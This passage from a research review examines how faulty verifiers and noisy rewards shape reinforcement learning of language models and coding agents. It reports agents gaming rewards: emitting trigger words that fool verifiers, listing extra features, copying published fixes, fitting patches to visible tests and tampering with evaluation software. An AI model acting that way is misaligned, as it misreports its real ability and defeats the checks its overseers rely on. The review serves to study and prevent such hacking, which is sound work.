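A likely explanation is how GRPO calculates advantages. If all 16 programs in a group fail and the noise reverses every verdict, they all get the same reward, so their advantages are still zero. If the noise reverses only one verdict, that wrong program gets an advantage of +3.87. Individual errors therefore create strong false signals in groups that would otherwise have no effect, and such groups are common when tasks are very hard or very easy.

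Random reward errors affect some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe mathematics experiments in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error that repeats can do far more damage. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a trigger word. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy was 85.6% with a clean verifier, levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly", and ended at 0.6% when it was "python".

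A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little reward compared with solving the problem. Replacing the faulty verifier with a trusted one on every tenth step also helped, since accuracy no longer levelled off and learning was only slower. Preventing the collapse required the trusted verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. This suggests that running a slow but accurate verifier on some training steps can help, although a developer may need to run it often.

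Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor J predicts the outcome of training. They add that a real verifier can have several interacting faults.

A coding agent runs tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and the surrounding software often repairs a malformed command and continues. If the final patch passes, GRPO reinforces the malformed command along with everything else. In the *Arctic-SWE* experiments, an existing training recipe with no penalty for malformed commands reached about 70% on 160 tasks that the model could sometimes solve, then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the data.

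Liu, Wang and colleagues next gave zero reward to runs with invalid commands, and the collapse came much later, at pass 42. But they checked commands only after the software had repaired them, and missed 6 of 13 kinds of malformed output. Once they also checked the original text, the collapse no longer occurred. The fault wasn't in the tests, so a stronger test suite wouldn't have fixed it.

### Measuring the true reward throughout training

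In most experiments, researchers can only estimate the damage from a faulty reward because they cannot judge each output exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where exact judgement is possible. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The program gives a high score to explanations that name the relevant features and no others.

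Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with several faulty verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every output, but its scores did not affect the training. The average true score was 0.731 at the start.

| What the training reward checked | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set of relevant features | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
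| Whether the explanation names all relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

In the second and third rows, the model learned to name too many features. A list of all ten always contains the relevant ones, and neither reward penalised extras. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. In the last row, the model almost always stated the right decision, so nearly every output got the same reward and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

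These verifiers resemble tests that check for every requested change but ignore unrequested ones. If extra changes make a program more likely to pass, training might encourage them in the same way. This is only an analogy, since the task was to explain decisions, not write code, but it is a good reason to run the training comparison that Abrich proposed for duplicate payment requests.

Arunkumar and colleagues could also predict the kind of damage before training. They measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two prepared explanations, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. At the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage in the original runs as those that scored too low. Repeat runs with other models and software confirmed that scoring too high is worse, but the amount of damage varied. The method needs examples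 of the behaviour that the model will later exploit. The prepared explanations included overlong lists, and an audit without those lists would have missed the main fault.

### Mistakes that pass on many tasks

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task can change its behaviour on others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies this with a tiny model that multiplies single-digit numbers. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. The researchers kept the error rate constant and varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

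A short calculation shows why this matters. Let V be the share of the model's answers that pass, and u the share of problems on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and the problems influence each other equally, the average push is

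$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

If 60% of all answers pass, training discourages a mistake that passes on 10% of problems and encourages one that passes on 80%. The overall pass rate rises as the model improves, so training may first encourage a mistake and later discourage it.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy was 84.0%. The ten runs in this last case varied a lot, and in half of them the share ended below its starting value, so the average doesn't prove that the mistake grew. It clearly did grow at a higher learning rate. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems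 sharing a mistake no longer mattered.

In experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The better repair targeted mistakes that the model makes on many problems. For generated code, tests that miss a habit of deleting failing checks may therefore deserve repair before tests that miss an odd error in one function, even if both currently cause the same number of undeserved rewards. It is still unknown whether the effect is equally strong in a large coding model.

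### Observations from laboratories

*The Verification Horizon* reports on the Qwen Team's training of its own coding agents. To find tasks with unreliable tests, the team built an agent that explores the repository and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team gave the agent examples and the reference fix, then compared its answers with human labels. Precision was 100% and recall 83% on clarity, while precision was 76% and recall 87% on whether the tests match the instruction. The second question is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests actually check.

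The team then trained an internal model with and without this filter. Training on the filtered tasks led to better results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This is the most controlled comparison in the Qwen evidence on repository tasks, but filtering changes which tasks the model practises as well as how accurate the rewards are. Unlike the *Arctic-SWE* comparison, this one therefore can't isolate the effect of better tests.

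The team also looked for suspicious behaviour in the records of training runs. The model's overall success rate was 59.99%.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a published solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |

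Only the first two were correlated with above-average success. These correlations may not be causal. Agents may tamper mainly on tasks they can't solve, so the low success rate in the last row doesn't show that tampering is harmless.

The Qwen Team reports that, with both the quality judge and behaviour monitoring in place, hacked solutions fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, while clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all attempts, their total fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the better model lower. Because the two measures were used together, these figures don't separate their effects. Monitoring probably matters a good deal for copied fixes, which tests alone can't detect.

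Rewarding hacks may also affect more than code quality. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment* (2025) links hacking learned in production training to broader misalignment, or harmful or unintended behaviour outside the original tasks. Zhang notes that honest mistakes lack the element of cheating behind that result, though Zhang's experiment didn't test this. If the distinction holds, a few programs like Program C could be more worrying than many like Program A, even though both kinds earn the same reward.

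### Why the results differ

The three comparisons of natural test suites differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Zhang | He and colleagues | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tasks | 250 functions | About 5,000 contest problems | 4,889 repository tasks |
| Steps | 400 | Up to 100 | 200 |
| Lead with stronger tests | 0.2 points | 2.5 points | At least 3.6 points |

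The quality of the new tests is probably part of the explanation. Zhang's extra tests rejected many acceptable programs, while Liu, Wang and colleagues required each new check to follow from the issue or from established behaviour. HardTestGen's tests rejected more incorrect programs than TACO's did and also accepted more correct ones.

The share of faulty tasks differed too. Zhang's audit flagged 77 of 250 tasks, while every task in the *Arctic-SWE* comparison had tests that accepted a known wrong patch. The calculation by Li and colleagues suggests that training could strengthen a general habit, such as fixing only part of an issue, if it passes the tests on most of those tasks. The mistakes in Zhang's study were mostly specific to one task, so the other tasks may have limited them. No experiment has tested this explanation on real code.

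Whether the model can reach a fault matters as much as whether the fault exists. Zhang's models showed no signs of deliberate hacking, but a small model that writes short functions has few ways to cheat compared with an agent that has a shell. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B hacked 19 when it had access to the network and the repository's full history, and none when it had neither. Its success rate was 65% with access and 50% without.

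Larger models may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. In an exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge programs without running them. It ranked a correct program above a wrong one 89% of the time for programs by the small model, but only 62% of the time for its own, where guessing would give 50%. This is a reason not to assume that results from 1.5-billion-parameter models carry over to larger ones, although the two sets of programs differed, so the test isn't a clean comparison of model strength.

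Longer training gives a policy more time to find a fault in its reward, but a late decline in performance can have other causes. In the main *Arctic-SWE* run, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and lost 8.6 points over the next 200 steps. Its reported training reward barely changed, but that reward counted every removed task as still solved. When the researchers retested the model on some of those tasks, its average reward had fallen from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500, because it was forgetting what it had learned. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks scored 0.97 both times.
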